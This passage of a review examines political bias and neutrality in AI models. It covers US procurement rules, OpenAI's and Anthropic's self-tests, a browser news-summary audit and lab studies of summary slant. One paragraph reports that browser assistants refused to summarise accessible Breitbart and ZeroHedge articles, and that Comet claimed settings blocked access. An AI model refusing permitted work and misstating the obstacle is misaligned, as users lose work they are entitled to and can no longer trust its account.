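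Approval is an imperfect baseline because people can approve of something false or withhold approval from something true. Hall accepts this, and told Harrison that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant. Hall also concedes that answers people find neutral could reinforce the status quo, and that large surveys are too expensive to repeat regularly. One compromise is to use evidence for factual questions and readers' approval for questions of value, but someone would have to sort the questions, and political opponents often disagree about which ones are factual.

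### What the US government asks of the AI it buys

The US government requires the AI models it buys to be neutral but has not chosen a baseline for neutrality. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. Its first principle, "truth-seeking", is close to the weight-of-evidence standard. It requires models to be truthful, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless users prompt those judgments or can readily see them.

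That exception allows a vendor to comply by disclosing its model's leanings, which is one of Fisher and colleagues' approximations. But the order isn't symmetrical, because the only "ideological dogma" it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause mainly of the American left. Hall complains that the administration has not explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship.

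The White House budget office issued the guidance in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by the office's director, Vought (2025), repeats the two principles but leaves out the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. They must ask vendors for at least an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased output. They may also request the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests using pairs of prompts on political topics. The guidance sets no minimum score for models, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

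Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors evaluate themselves and that users' complaints usually go to the vendor instead of the government. Hickok's example is Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Agencies kept using it after campaign groups, including Hickok's own, sent the budget office examples of its conspiratorial output.

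Federal buyers have since adopted different wording. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, a June 2026 draft from the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, would have required contractors to "ensure" that their models complied with the "unbiased AI principles". Several commenters objected to that term. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency then removed most uses of it, along with the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors now have to make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity, and to report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The government may run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content".

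The Pentagon kept the original language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October memo with templates for writing the two principles into contracts. In the memo, the official responsible stresses that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) presents a test of about 500 prompts. They cover 100 topics, each with five questions that range from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral prompt asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". One of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5 thinking, graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looked for five faults:

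- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI's baseline is its published rules for how its models should behave, illustrated by reference answers. Even the reference answers don't score 0 for bias. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models, for which OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o). Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative prompts did. However, the score has no plus or minus sign, so it doesn't show which side the answers favoured.

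OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes nonpolitical responses such as recipes and computer code. If only 1% of responses were about politics, 0.01% of the total would equal 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test based on symmetry. Anthropic gave each model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair written from opposing political perspectives. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. But the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which tell them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without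 such instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that these instructions can make an appreciable difference.

A high score means that a model treats opposite requests alike, not that any single answer is balanced. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other model, but did so in only 46% of its answers. Two equally persuasive one-sided essays would score well, although a user who asked for one would see only that side. When the evidence favors one side, two answers that made it look equally strong for both would create false balance. A model can also write equally well for both sides on request and still lean when someone asks an open question. That may be why Grok scored well here even though American readers in Hall's study rated its answers as left-leaning.

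Newer Claude models score higher. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run website The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic gave its Claude 5.5 models 99% in October 2026. The site could not find how many prompt pairs Anthropic used or who or what graded them. It ran its own test of 36 pairs on two of those models, with a judge from outside Anthropic, and they passed 34 to 36. That is too few pairs to confirm the 99%, because a model that was even-handed 94% of the time would pass all 36 about one time in nine.

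Hall objects to companies grading themselves. A model may not detect biases it acquired in training, AI grades often differ from the public's, and people are unlikely to trust a company's verdict on its own product. Anthropic has partly addressed these objections. It published the prompts and grading instructions so that others can repeat the test, and its grader scored two competitors above Anthropic's models. When Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second grader, it agreed with the first on 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%.

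But two AI graders could agree because they share a blind spot, and these two didn't always agree. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, their even-handedness results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether a polite evasion counts as unequal treatment.

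Neither test was designed for news. OpenAI left out web search because separate systems find and select the sources. Anthropic's tasks, which included arguments, essays, stories and jokes, each called for a single answer to a short prompt. Yet Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, lists following the news among the ways people use Claude for politics.

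## Summaries in web browsers compared with the articles they summarise

In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) compared AI summaries with the original news articles, which neither company's test did. They scored the slant of 13,777 political articles and 41,331 AI summaries of them. The summaries were less slanted on average, but about seven in ten slanted articles got a summary at least as slanted as the original.

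### How the audit worked

The researchers audited the summary features of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Each browser has a built-in assistant, such as Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge, that can summarise the open page. Google's *The new era of browsing* describes Chrome's assistant as built on the Gemini 3 model and opening in a side panel, so a reader can see the summary and the article together.

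The sample started with 1,000 articles from each of 15 US outlets. The articles were published between January 2024 and June 2025 and had headlines that a classifier had labelled political. Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings put five of the outlets on the left (MSNBC, the New York Times, CNN, NBC News and the Guardian), five in the centre (the Associated Press, Reuters, The Hill, Forbes and CBS News) and five on the right (Reason, The Free Press, the Wall Street Journal, One America News Network and Fox News). These ratings served only to choose and group the outlets, and the slant scores came from the texts.

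In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in each browser, requested a summary using the browser's default function and saved the result. It started a new conversation each time so that one article couldn't influence the next summary. The researchers used paid subscriptions for paywalled outlets, so the assistants had the full text. They kept only articles that all three browsers had summarised, so differences between the browsers can't come from differences in the articles.

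The researchers also considered two right-wing sites, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, but dropped them because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages. Comet, for example, replied that the user's or organisation's settings prevented it from accessing Breitbart's pages, although the articles were accessible. The results therefore exclude some of the most partisan sites that Americans read. They also cover only English-language news for an American audience, and the makers of these browsers keep revising them.

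OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model scored every article and summary from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right), with 0 meaning no ideological slant. The prompt included definitions of left and right based on American economic and social issues, and instructions to judge the author's framing, tone and evaluative language. GPT-5.2 also labelled each text as negative, neutral or positive toward Democrats and, separately, toward Republicans. The prompts were the same for articles and summaries.

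### How much slant the summaries removed

GPT-5.2 scored 2,919 articles as left-leaning, 2,477 as right-leaning and 8,381 as neutral. On average across the three browsers, 28.3% of the left-leaning articles and 33.3% of the right-leaning ones got less slanted summaries, and 94.7% of the neutral articles got neutral summaries.

The percentages apply to groups of very different sizes, so counts are easier to compare. For an average browser, about 1,650 slanted articles got a milder summary, and about 440 neutral articles got a slanted one. Roughly 1,500 of the milder summaries were neutral, and the other 150 or so were moderately slanted summaries of strongly slanted articles. The number of neutral texts therefore rose by about 1,050, from 61% of the articles to 68% of the summaries.

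Xia and colleagues also state that only 2.6% of neutral articles got summaries with an ideological slant. But if 94.7% stayed neutral, 5.3% gained a slant. The 2.6% seems to be the average of the rates for left-leaning and right-leaning summaries, which should be added to give the total share. Their 1.6% figure for partisan stances appears to have the same problem, since the label counts imply that 2.8% of articles neutral toward Democrats and 3.6% of those neutral toward Republicans got a partisan summary. The correction doubles the rate at which browsers introduced slant, but they still removed it far more often.

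The three browsers differed greatly. The table shows the two averages defined earlier, calculated from the label counts with 0 on GPT-5.2's scale as the centre.

| Texts | Neutral | Mean slant | Mean distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 60.8% | −0.02 | 0.41 |
| Edge summaries | 74.8% | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| Chrome summaries | 67.9% | −0.01 | 0.33 |
| Comet summaries | 62.7% | 0.00 | 0.38 |

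Edge's summaries reduced the mean distance from the centre by more than a third, Chrome's by a fifth and Comet's by only 6%. Comet softened about a fifth of slanted articles but gave a slant to between 600 and 850 neutral ones, which cancelled most of the effect. A reader who switched from articles to Comet's summaries would see almost as many slanted texts as before.

Edge's summaries were individually the most centrist, but their mean slant was slightly further left than that of the articles, because Edge removed more right-leaning slant than left-leaning slant. The change in mean slant was tiny on a scale from −2 to +2, but it means that Edge's summaries were more centrist than the articles by only one of the two averages, which is why the averages need separate columns.

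### Whether scoring errors could explain the result

Random scoring errors alone would not produce the gap between 1,650 and 440. If the summaries preserved each article's slant exactly, and GPT-5.2 made mistakes equally often on articles and summaries, some slanted articles would still get summaries labelled neutral, and some neutral articles would get summaries labelled slanted. But the total number of neutral labels would be about the same for articles and summaries, so these two groups would be about the same size. With 440 articles in each group, for instance, 8% of slanted articles would seem to lose their slant and 5% of neutral articles would seem to gain one. In fact, the number of neutral labels rose by 1,050.

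That reasoning also addresses regression to the mean, which can inflate the percentages but not the total. Even if every move from neutral to slanted was an error, and an equal number of moves from slanted to neutral were also errors, about 1,050 articles, or 19% of the slanted ones, would still have lost their slant.

Errors that affect summaries differently from articles are harder to rule out. For example, a summary may score as neutral simply because it is short, as described earlier. Xia and colleagues found that longer articles were no more likely to lose their ideological slant after controlling for browser, outlet and topic, which counts against this explanation. However, longer articles were more likely to lose a partisan stance, anger or fear, as would be expected if compression were partly responsible.

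Article length is an imperfect test, though, because the length of the summary matters more. A four-sentence sample is about as likely to miss every slanted sentence in a 60-sentence article as in a 20-sentence one, if the same share of sentences is slanted in both.

The judge's instructions may also have contributed. GPT-5.2 was instructed not to count views that an author "merely quotes, paraphrases, or describes." If a columnist writes that a tax cut is theft and the summary begins "The article argues that the tax cut is theft," a judge that followed the instructions strictly could label the column left-leaning and the summary neutral, because the summary only describes the view. Yet the summary repeats the whole argument. Attribution helps readers by telling them whose opinion they are reading, but it is a smaller change than removing the opinion. Most summaries of slanted articles still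 scored as slanted, so the judge evidently didn't always apply the rule that strictly.

AI judges also tend to overuse the neutral label. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found a pull towards the centre across nine language models, both in their ratings of articles and in the summaries they wrote. If judges overused the label equally for articles and summaries, they would understate the slant in both, and the comparison would roughly hold. If they overused it more for summaries, summaries would seem to soften the articles' slant more than they do.

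The human check was too small to settle this. Two annotators labelled 25 articles and their 75 summaries, and agreed on 79% of the texts. GPT-5.2 matched one of them on 80%, but with the audit's mix of labels, a judge that always answered "neutral" would match about two-thirds of the time. The average F1 score across the five points of the scale was only .47. This must be partly because the average gives the far-left and far-right labels as much weight as the others, although GPT-5.2 gave them to fewer than 2% of articles, so a few errors on these rare labels lower the score a lot.

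Xia and colleagues point out that most disagreements were between neighbouring points of the scale, and that a score giving partial credit for near misses was much higher, at .90. But neutral and moderately slanted texts are also only one point apart, and nearly all the softening in the audit consists of moves of that size. The net rise in neutral texts, 7.6 percentage points, would amount to about six summaries in a sample of 75, so a slight tendency to call summaries neutral could easily go unnoticed. GPT-5.2 did better on the simpler question of stance, matching the annotator on 92% of texts for Democrats and 82% for Republicans, and those labels also show softening.

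The direction of the effect is probably real, especially for Edge and Chrome, but its size is uncertain. Human readers could help estimate the size more precisely by comparing a few hundred articles with their summaries and with extracts of equal length.

### Why right-leaning text lost more of its slant

Edge softened 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. The rates were nearly equal for Chrome (28% of right-leaning and 30% of left-leaning articles) and Comet (19% and 21%). All three browsers summarised the same articles, so the way the articles were written can't by itself explain why only Edge had a large gap.

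Xia and colleagues looked for the cause by reading 15 sets of summaries, each containing all three browsers' versions of one article. In one set, Comet's summary said the article "argues that blaming Trump" was misleading. Edge's began by saying that the article discussed whether Trump was responsible, which presents the author's conclusion as an open question. Edge usually introduced its text as a "clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" in 6.6% of summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of summaries of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may be biased toward toning down pro-Republican content.

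The word "neutral" is a clue to Edge's behaviour but does not fully explain it, because it appeared in only about 55 summaries of pro-Republican articles, whereas Edge softened about 110 more of those articles than Chrome did. The word could also have affected the scoring. The accuracy prompt, used with the judge's successor, GPT-5.5, included an instruction to strip out introductory remarks. The slant prompt did not, so GPT-5.2 may have been scoring summaries that were labelled as neutral.

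Another possibility is that the judge and Edge's assistant treated similar kinds of writing as neutral. The audit doesn't identify the model behind Edge, but before it began, Microsoft's *Available today* announced that GPT-5.2 was available in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's workplace assistant. Research on whether AI judges favour models from their own family is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave somewhat higher quality scores to text from their own model families. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own output, only a general preference for text written by models. Both papers concern quality or preference, so they don't show how a judge would score slant.

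In the audit, Edge stood out in removing ideological slant, anger and fear, all of which GPT-5.2 scored. On general negativity, which a separate classifier scored, Edge was almost level with Chrome. This pattern would fit if Edge's summaries reflect the same idea of neutrality as GPT-5.2's scores, but Edge might also be better at removing some things than others. Rescoring the summaries with a judge from another company would help to separate the two explanations.

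In all three browsers, summaries softened the stance of articles favourable to Republicans more often than that of articles hostile to them, with average rates of 41.2% and 22.6%. The corresponding rates for Democrats were 34.9% and 33.3%.

To see why, Xia and colleagues read 20 articles and their 60 summaries. They suggest that praise is easier to neutralise than criticism because it often depends on positive framing or one-sided quotation, while criticism tends to be the substance of an article. They also suggest that summaries can drop criticism of Democrats because it is often a secondary theme in articles that praise Republicans, whereas criticism of Republicans tends to fill the whole article. In support, they note that 27% of anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican, but only 14% of anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic.

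The claim about praise doesn't explain much without the claim about secondary themes, since browsers softened praise and criticism of Democrats at nearly the same rate. The overlap figures can also account for only part of the difference between the parties. Browsers softened 33.3% of anti-Democratic articles and 22.6% of anti-Republican ones. If they treated both parties alike, they would have to soften criticism about 93% of the time when it came with praise for the other side and 11% of the time when it stood alone to produce those figures. Such a wide gap is hard to believe. With more plausible rates of 50% and 20%, the overlap would produce about 4 of the 10.7 percentage points observed. Criticism of Republicans may also be harder to remove for reasons the overlap figures don't capture. For example, it may concern a court case or a vote that a summary has to mention.

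Overall, the summaries were less negative than the articles about both parties, by similar amounts, even though browsers softened pro-Republican articles at a higher rate. GPT-5.2 labelled 4,203 articles hostile to Republicans and only 835 favourable to them, so browsers softened more of the hostile articles (about 950) than the favourable ones (about 340). Hostile articles outnumbered favourable ones by 3,368 for Republicans and 1,384 for Democrats. Among an average browser's summaries, those margins shrank to about 2,830 and 910. Republicans gained slightly more than Democrats in Chrome and Comet, and slightly less in Edge.

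Supporters of either party could find an accurate statistic here to complain about. The summaries change the tone of pro-Republican articles more often than that of anti-Republican ones. Across the 15 outlets, the summaries still contain far more criticism of Republicans than praise, but less criticism than the original articles.

### Differences between outlets and topics

Browsers removed slant more often than they added it for left, centre and right outlets. But they were most likely to soften articles that went against their outlet's usual leaning. Right-leaning articles got milder summaries 62% of the time when they came from left-leaning outlets and 42% of the time when they came from centrist ones. When browsers added slant to a neutral article, it usually matched the outlet's. In right-leaning outlets, 9% of neutral articles got right-leaning summaries and 1% got left-leaning ones.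 In left-leaning outlets, 6% got left-leaning summaries and almost none got right-leaning ones.

Xia and colleagues suggest that the outlet's leaning may influence the summarisers, for example because the assistant can recognise the site, though they add that the articles themselves may differ. Scoring errors would produce the same pattern. If GPT-5.2 labels a Fox News article left-leaning, the label has a fair chance of being wrong, because few Fox articles lean left. The mistake may not recur when the model scores the summary, in which case the summary appears to have moved toward the outlet's usual position. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by showing a browser the same article under different outlets' names.

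The direction of the shift also varied by subject. On gender and diversity policy, 14% of neutral articles got left-leaning summaries and 3% got right-leaning ones. For immigration, the figures were 10% and 2%, and browsers softened 36% of right-leaning articles but only 16% of left-leaning ones. On Israel and the Middle East, by contrast, browsers softened 45% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones. Summaries of articles on guns, religion and the economy also shifted to the right.

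Xia and colleagues see a partial match with issue ownership, the public's tendency to associate each issue with the party it trusts more to handle it. Summaries moved left on gender and abortion, which are usually seen as Democratic issues, and right on several Republican ones. Immigration, traditionally a Republican issue, doesn't fit this pattern. Whatever the cause, an average over all subjects can make a browser look balanced when it leans left on one issue and right on another. A reader who mainly follows immigration news would get a different slant from one who mainly follows the Middle East.

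### Emotion, style and what gets lost

The summaries were also calmer than the articles. Browsers toned down anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it, and added it to only 2.3% of those that didn't. Edge reduced anger in 73% of angry articles, Chrome in 53% and Comet in 42%. On average, the browsers removed negative language in general at a rate of 34.8% and added it at a rate of 8.8%.

Fear was more persistent. Browser summaries reduced it in 21.2% of fearful articles and introduced it in 11.7% of articles that had none. The researchers read 70 articles that expressed no fear but gained some in all three summaries, usually because the summary kept an alarming claim and cut the context around it. One MSNBC article examined a proposal to send Americans cheques from government savings over 20 paragraphs, with quotations from both sides and detailed arithmetic. The summaries opened by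 saying that the cheques were almost certainly not going to happen. Another article reported first that firefighters had brought a fire under control and then how it began. Its summaries gave the same facts but started with the fire breaking out, which made them more frightening.

The summaries were also written more plainly than the articles. A separate classifier rated them as clearer in 80.3% of cases where the article had been hard to follow, and less personal in 72.7% of cases where the article had foregrounded opinions or individual stories. Browsers removed clickbait and sensationalism from 86.6% of the articles that used them, but fewer than 2% of articles did. However, 78% of the most engaging articles got less engaging summaries. On average, 82.8% of a summary's sentences were fully supported by the article, so the change in tone came mostly from selecting and rewording the article's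 content, and only rarely from inventing facts.

Xia and colleagues caution that calmer summaries can misrepresent what a journalist meant to convey, because framing, emphasis and emotional tone can tell readers how important or urgent an event is. A journalist may have good reason to write angrily about a prison where inmates are dying, for example. The sample also included opinion writing, in which the slant was often intentional. The classifier found that about 7% of the articles consisted mainly of subjective views or personal experience.

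Xia and colleagues mention an argument that evaluative language makes journalists' perspectives more transparent. If an article uses loaded words and quotes only one side, a summary might replace the loaded words but keep the one-sided quotations. GPT-5.2 could then score the summary as more neutral than the article, while readers of the summary would have less reason to suspect that the other side was missing.

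## Laboratory tests of AI summaries and AI-written news

Xia and colleagues found that browser summaries were milder than the articles, but they could not explain why because the companies keep the models' instructions private. In a laboratory test, researchers choose the model, the prompt and the articles, so they can change one and keep the others fixed. Two such tests from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, language models drifted toward the political centre even when instructed not to. In the other, very little of what models wrote counted as centrist.

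### Centre-collapse

Kennedy and colleagues found the drift toward the centre in two experiments they ran on nine models in January 2026. Five were large commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2), and four were smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, Phi 4 mini and Qwen 3).

In the first experiment, each model read 12,000 articles from the AllSides collection and labelled them Left, Center or Right. AllSides had given each label to a third of the articles, so random guessing would match its labels 33% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched them most often, at 48%, with GPT-5 just behind. Ministral 3 matched them 33.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. All five commercial models and three of the open ones answered "Center" too often, though the tendency was weaker in the open models. The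 other open model, Llama 3.1, tended to place articles further right than AllSides had.

Kennedy and colleagues call this overuse of the middle label "centre-collapse". Some of these "Center" labels may be reasonable. A routine report on a budget vote will usually carry the label "Right" if a right-leaning outlet ran it, but "Center" is arguably the correct label for the text itself.

Not all models err toward the middle. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) tested four older models on a similar labelling task, using articles on elections, race, immigration, LGBT issues and abortion. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most likely to call a left or right article centrist. When Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 were wrong, they tended to pick the opposite side.

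In their second experiment, Kennedy and colleagues had each model write summaries of 1,000 other articles, in about 100 tokens (roughly 75 words), under four instructions. The summary had to be faithful to the article, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro then gave each summary one label without seeing the article. The table shows how often that label matched the intended one. For faithful summaries, the intended label is the one AllSides gave the article.

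| Model | Faithful | Centrist | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6% | 97.4% | 84.5% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9% | 95.2% | 51.9% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5% | 95.2% | 64.4% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 93.6% | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Grok 4 | 44.2% | 92.4% | 95.3% | 83.4% |

Summaries that missed their intended slant mostly scored as Center and rarely as the opposite side. Only a third of DeepSeek's attempts at a right-leaning summary scored as Right, and most of the others scored as Center. The open-weight models did even worse, with 7% to 17% of their attempts at right-leaning summaries scoring as Right.

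Grok 4 wrote slanted text on request far more reliably than the other models, especially right-leaning text. Kennedy and colleagues tentatively attribute this to less cautious safety training. But it is weak evidence of how Grok would summarise the news for someone who just wants to know what happened. Under the faithful instruction, Grok matched the AllSides label on only seven more articles in 1,000 than Gemini did, a difference that could easily be chance. Its centrist summaries also scored as Center nearly as often as the other models' did.

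Gemini 3 Pro, which judged the summaries, was itself one of the models that overused "Center". It could have scored a mildly right-leaning summary as centrist, so the test may have missed slight slants. That can't explain Grok's lead, since the same judge scored every model.

Of Zhang and colleagues' four models, the older Gemini mislabelled right-leaning articles the least and left-leaning ones the most. This suggests that the gap between left and right doesn't come from Gemini being worse at recognising right-leaning text. If Gemini 3 Pro has the same tendency, the models really did write weaker right-leaning summaries than left-leaning ones.

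For ordinary news use, the faithful column matters most, and it is also the easiest to misread. It might seem that models lost or changed the slant of more than half the articles. But Gemini 3 Pro often disagreed with AllSides about the full articles too. In the labelling experiment its agreement, after correcting for chance, was 0.205. With three equally common labels, that corresponds to this accuracy:

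accuracy = 1/3 + 0.205 × 2/3 ≈ 47%

Gemini, the judge, matched about 47% of labels when it read whole articles and 41% to 44% when it read the commercial models' faithful summaries. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different articles, but most of the mismatch probably existed before the models summarized the articles. Measuring how much slant the summaries removed would require Gemini's label for each of the 1,000 full articles as a baseline.

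The experiment is good evidence that most models resist writing slanted summaries, but weak evidence that they soften the slant of what they summarise. The 92% to 97% figures for centrist summaries show that a model can produce text that Gemini labels centrist when prompted to. That test is fairly easy to pass because Gemini tends to choose that label.

### Merging articles from the left, centre and right

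Summarising one article gives a model little choice of material. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested the harder task of combining several articles about the same event. They built FairNews, a dataset of 742 articles on 181 events. Every event has at least one article each from a left, a centre and a right outlet, as rated by AllSides.

The researchers ran 13 open models from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families. The basic prompt asked only for a comprehensive summary that combined the documents, and didn't mention politics. In one test, they used sets with equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, and measured the political make-up of the summaries with a BERT model trained on AllSides articles. They reasoned that an unbiased summary would be about 33% each left, centre and right.

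No model came close, with centre shares ranging from 4% to 22%. The table lists some of the models and their sizes in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 41% | 21% | 38% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 39% | 7% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 54% | 7% | 39% |
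| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 27% | 22% | 51% |

For ten of the 13 models, more summaries were classified as right-leaning than left-leaning, which is surprising given how often other research finds that language models lean left. The classifier may label AI prose as right-leaning too often. Differences between models are more trustworthy, and they are large. The biggest Gemma model had 66% of its summaries classified as right-leaning, compared with 39% for the smallest Qwen model.

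Larger models weren't reliably fairer. Huang and colleagues used five measures of fairness, including the balance between sides and the share of sentences with a neutral tone, and mid-sized models generally did best across all five. The order of the articles in the prompt made no significant difference, which rules out the simple explanation that models favour whichever side comes first.

The researchers also tried to fix the problem with four prompts that asked for fairness, including one that told the model to act as a fair summariser and one that gave step-by-step guidelines. How much the prompts changed the balance between sides depended on the model, and the step-by-step version was the most consistent. However, in all three model families, the fairness prompts led models to mention fewer of the people and organisations in the articles, so a more balanced summary may tell readers less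 about who was involved.

Huang and colleagues compared the tone toward the most frequently named people and organisations in the articles and in the summaries. The mismatch barely changed under any prompt. Adding "be neutral" to a product's instructions might therefore improve its overall balance without changing how it portrays a particular politician.

### Why the two results clash

Much of the disagreement between the two papers must come from what the researchers asked the models to do and how they scored the results, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 appears in both papers with very different results. In one paper, it mostly failed to write right-leaning text when told to, and most of those failures were scored as Center. In the other, only 7% of its summaries were scored as centre. The choice of models may also explain some of the disagreement, since Kennedy and colleagues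 included the leading commercial models of late 2025, while Huang and colleagues used only open ones.

Kennedy and colleagues gave each summary a single label, while Huang and colleagues measured each side's share of a summary. They used their classifier to label each sentence when checking whether the sides had equal space. When checking whether a summary kept the proportions of its sources, they ran the classifier on the whole text and treated its confidence in each label as that side's share.

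Suppose a ten-sentence summary of an immigration bill has four sentences that sound left-leaning, four that sound right-leaning and two that sound neutral. A judge that has to choose one label would probably say "Center", because the text as a whole favours neither side. Counting sentences gives a centre share of only 20%. Both scores are accurate, and they differ in much the same way as mean slant and mean distance from the centre, but for the sentences within one summary.

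Confidence scores can also be misleading. If the classifier gives a summary a 45% probability of being left-leaning and a 45% probability of being right-leaning, only 10% remains for the centre. The summary then appears to have very little centrist content, when the low score actually reflects the classifier's uncertainty between left and right.

The choice of judge matters at least as much. Chandra and colleagues' judges gave different results for the Guardian as well as the BBC. BERT labelled 21% of the Guardian's coverage during the Israel–Hamas war as Centre, while Gemini labelled 62% that way. BERT also produced the small centre share in FairNews, and a newer Gemini model labelled many summaries as centrist in the study by Kennedy and colleagues.

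This also casts doubt on the expected 33%. That figure is the share of input articles that came from centre outlets, whereas the classifier estimates a summary's centre share from its text. If the classifier would have given the input articles themselves a centre share of only 15%, a summary with 15% would have preserved their balance exactly. Scoring the articles and the summaries with the same classifier, as the browser audit did with its own judge, would have avoided this problem.

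A classifier trained on publishers' labels may also pick up house style. Centre outlets in such collections include wire services, which have distinctive ways of attributing statements and opening a story. An AI summary isn't written like a wire report even when it is just as even-handed, so the classifier might label it Left or Right because it lacks those features. This is a guess, but it would explain the low centre share that Huang and colleagues found for every model.

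Some of the difference is probably real, though. A model that merges three articles has to handle arguments from both sides, and may well put a left-leaning claim next to a right-leaning one. The FairNews summaries were also mostly 250 to 400 words long, several times the length Kennedy and colleagues asked for, and longer text has more chances to include something slanted. A reader who dislikes any partisan claims might find the merged summary less centrist than a single wire report, while someone who wants to hear from both sides might prefer it.

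Running each paper's judge on the other paper's summaries would show how much of their disagreement comes from how they measure slant. For now, it would be a mistake to cite Kennedy and colleagues as proof that AI summaries are centrist, or Huang and colleagues as proof that they are polarised.

### "Neutral" summaries beside left and right coverage

Neither experiment directly measures what happens to the slant of a single article. *What Stays and What Goes* (2026), by Savgira, Kreiss and Hosseinmardi, comes closer, using custom prompts for chatbots. Xia and colleagues cite it as evidence that summarising reduces ideological bias under controlled conditions. This agrees with their own results for browsers, so the softening doesn't seem to be limited to browsers. They also cite its finding that the summaries differ depending on whether the article came from a liberal or a conservative outlet.

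Zhang and colleagues tested neutrality without using labels. They took 1,018 political events that left, centre and right outlets had all covered, and had four models summarise the centre outlet's report on each event in "a neutral and objective tone". They then checked whether each summary was more like the left outlet's article or the right outlet's.

To do this they used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content so that similar texts have similar lists. The similarity of a summary a and an article b is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

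similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in the same position in the two lists and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for how large the numbers in each list are. Identical lists score 1. The summary's lean is its similarity to the right-leaning outlet's article minus its similarity to the left-leaning outlet's.

For most events the two similarities were nearly equal. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned further right than the other three models, and the largest gap, between Gemini and GPT-4o mini, was 0.005. With over 1,000 events, a gap that small can be statistically significant and still hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues put it at 0.14 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, Gemini's summary was more right-leaning than GPT-4o mini's for about 56% of events.

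But embeddings are affected by everything in a text, including which facts it mentions and in how much detail. Two articles can report the same speech in nearly the same words and draw opposite conclusions from it. A larger difference in slant could therefore exist despite a small gap in similarity, and the gap may also reflect something other than slant.

The experiment also lacks a score for the centre reports themselves. If the centre outlet's article on a trade deal resembled the right outlet's, a perfectly faithful summary would also resemble the right outlet's. The experiment therefore can't show whether any of the four models moved a report to the left or right. Comparisons between the models are unaffected, because they all summarised the same reports.

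Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a summary's quality is related to its political lean, assuming that a better summary is more similar to both articles. But they contradict themselves about the direction. They first say that summaries closely resembling both sides' coverage are closer to the right's, then conclude that higher-quality summaries lean left. Neither claim can be relied on without the underlying numbers.

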